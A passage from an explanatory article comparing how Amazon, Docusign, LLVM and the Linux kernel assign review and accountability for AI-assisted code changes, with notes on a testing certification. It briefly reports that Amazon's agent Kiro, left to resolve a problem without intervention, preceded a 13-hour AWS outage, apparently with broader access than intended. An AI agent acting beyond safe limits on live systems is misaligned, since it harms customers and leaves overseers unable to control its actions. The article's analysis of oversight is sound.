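*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a single week in March 2026. One kept customers from paying, seeing prices or opening their accounts for six hours. The *Financial Times* reported that an internal Amazon document prepared for a meeting had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting.

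Amazon disputes this account. It says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still calls the cause unrelated to AI because, in its view, the real failure was that its systems let one team's mistake spread too far. Both descriptions can be true, since the wrong advice may have started an incident that then grew because safeguards were weak.

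The wiki case matters for review rules whichever description of it is better. The model gave advice and a person made the change, so a rule covering only AI-written code would not have applied. The kernel's guidelines come closer to covering the case, because they call for contributors to disclose a tool that found the problem as well as one that wrote the fix. A reviewer who knew that the engineer's information came from a model might have asked how old the wiki page was.

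The approval rules are in dispute too. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* repeats the *Financial Times* report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies this and told Fortune (2026) that these engineers need no such approval. But Roytburg, citing documents obtained by CNBC, reports that senior vice president Dave Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 of the most important systems, during which engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it.

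These reports don't necessarily contradict Amazon's denial that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. A rule for 335 critical systems would apply to every change to them, whether or not the engineer had used AI. If that is what Amazon did, it chose the more sensible rule, since a mistake in the checkout does the same harm however the code was written.

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, allowed the company's coding agent Kiro to make changes, and a 13-hour outage followed, according to Techzine. A senior employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and that such outages were "entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls.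 It has since added mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Stack noted that AWS didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

"User error" could describe a moral crumple zone, but there is little evidence of one. Amazon named no employee, and in both cases it described changes to its safeguards or guidance. But if the employee is right that the outages were foreseeable, whoever decided what the agent could access has at least as much to explain as the engineer who started it.

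### Proof before review at Docusign

Docusign, which makes software for signing contracts, has more detailed guidelines. Its chief technology officer, Sagnik Nandy, says in IT Brew's *How Docusign is leaning in on AI (and code review and champions)* that AI has helped create about three-quarters of the company's new code. About five senior engineers wrote the guidelines after gathering feedback from about 75 colleagues, roughly one per team.

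The guidelines call for proof that someone has tested the code before review, a label on AI-assisted changes, and mutation testing. The company also built a reviewing agent that incorporates its internal rules, such as how programs may access databases. A person still reviews the result.

Requiring proof first makes Willison's rule a company procedure. It would have helped the shop's tester less than it helps a reviewer of ordinary code, because eighty passing refund tests look like proof, and the one that wrongly expects €24.30 would also have passed mutation testing. Under Docusign's rules, a reviewer would catch that error only by comparing the amount with the refund policy.

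IT Brew reports that human reviewers "remain accountable" for code that reaches production, and also that Nandy says the engineer is still responsible for code even when AI writes it. These statements may refer to different people. If an engineer asks a coding agent for a change and a colleague approves it, either of them could be accountable. LLVM and the kernel avoid this ambiguity by naming the contributor as the accountable person.

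One of Docusign's newer agents watches the live systems for signs of errors, starts work without an engineer's request, passes the repair to a coding agent and prepares the result for human review. The reviewer may therefore be the first person to see the change. Under LLVM's policy, a person would have to read the change before asking a colleague to review it. Docusign could get the same effect by assigning an engineer to act as the author of each automatic repair and having someone else review it.

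### What a tester's certificate covers

Testers can also take an exam on the subject. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) publishes syllabuses that training companies teach from, including the *Certified Tester Specialist Level Testing with Generative AI (CT-GenAI) Syllabus*, dated 25 July 2025. iSQI, which offers the certification, says a minor update, version 1.1, took effect on 27 April 2026.

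One chapter covers the risks of using generative AI in testing. Candidates learn what hallucinations (invented facts), reasoning errors and biases are, and how to detect and reduce them. The training also covers leaks of private data. In the refund tests, a tester who knows that models make reasoning errors has a reason to recalculate the amounts. She still needs the shop's refund policy, which a general syllabus can't include.

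A certificate describes a person's knowledge, while the rules at LLVM or Docusign apply to a particular piece of work. It can help an employer meet the condition of competence, one of those that Bach and colleagues set for an operator. It can't give the tester more than an afternoon for 400 tests or the power to stop a release. Her employer still has to decide whether she, her manager or somebody else must explain a missed error.

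### Stakes, time and the power to refuse

Among the rules that apply to actual work, only Amazon's reported reset sorts changes directly by what a failure would cost.

| | Who must check | Who answers | What calls for extra review |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | The contributor, then maintainers | The contributor | Doubt about whether the change is worth the maintainers' time |
| Linux kernel | The submitter, then maintainers | The submitter | The amount a tool generated, and the maintainer's judgement |
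| Amazon's reset, as NDTV reports it | Two reviewers | Not specified | A change to one of 335 critical systems |
| Docusign | The author tests, then a person reviews | The engineer or the reviewer | Not specified |

Under the kernel's guidelines, contributors should expect more scrutiny the more of their work a tool generated, which resembles Bolton and Bach's condition about volume. The amount of generated code is a reasonable guide to how much could be wrong, but a poor guide to how much damage an error could do. One generated line in the code that saves files could destroy data on millions of computers, while 2,000 generated lines for a rare device could affect only its few owners. Maintainers can correct for this by asking for extra tests on any patch.

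A maintainer of LLVM or the Linux kernel can also reject a patch because its author can't explain it, and the author can't order her to accept it by a deadline. The policies let maintainers spend less time on work that nobody has read, although they don't give them more hours.

Reviewers in companies have less protection, because someone else usually sets their deadlines. Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, and several engineers told the *Financial Times* that they were dealing with more urgent incidents as a result. Amazon disputes that the cuts increased disruptions. A rule requiring two reviews works only if the reviewers have enough time. If a reviewer with enough time catches 60% of serious errors, two working independently would catch 84%. But if the extra work rushes them and each catches 35%, together they would catch 58%, slightly fewer than one reviewer with enough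 time.

Amazon has since made it easier for engineers to refuse the tool, though not the deadline. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that guidelines the company published in October 2026 say engineers should tell their managers when AI doesn't help their work and explain why. The guidelines call this "a finding, not a failing". They also call it deeply flawed to measure productivity by lines of code or by tokens, the units of text that a model processes. In May, Amazon had shut down an unofficial ranking of AI use after employees reportedly ran agents on pointless tasks to climb it.

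That should weaken the incentive behind Bach's productivity paradox, because a tester who works out every refund herself has an official reason to give. But the incentive remains. Under the memo, managers can still use usage figures with care, and they should look at the heaviest and lightest users on their teams and find out whether the heaviest users' output has risen to match. A manager who counts approved tests as output would still prefer a tester who only glances at each test.

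### Whether the rules work

The projects' policies give no figures for errors caught or missed, and neither does IT Brew's account of Docusign. AI helps with three-quarters of Docusign's new code, which shows how much the company relies on its rules but doesn't measure how well they work. Amazon's statements don't compare incidents before and after its changes. Meta has published better figures for RADAR, but they mostly cover changes it chose because they were unlikely to cause trouble.

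Even a fall in incidents would be weak evidence that new rules work, because companies tend to tighten their rules after an unusually bad week. Suppose a website normally has one severe incident a week and then has four. If the new rules achieve nothing, the next 13 weeks should average about one a week, and a manager who compares them with the bad week will see a three-quarters drop.

Amazon could have learned more by requiring two reviews for half of the 335 systems, chosen at random, and comparing the two halves. There might be too few severe incidents in ninety days to show a difference, so Amazon would also need to count smaller faults, or plant some and see how many each group of reviewers found.
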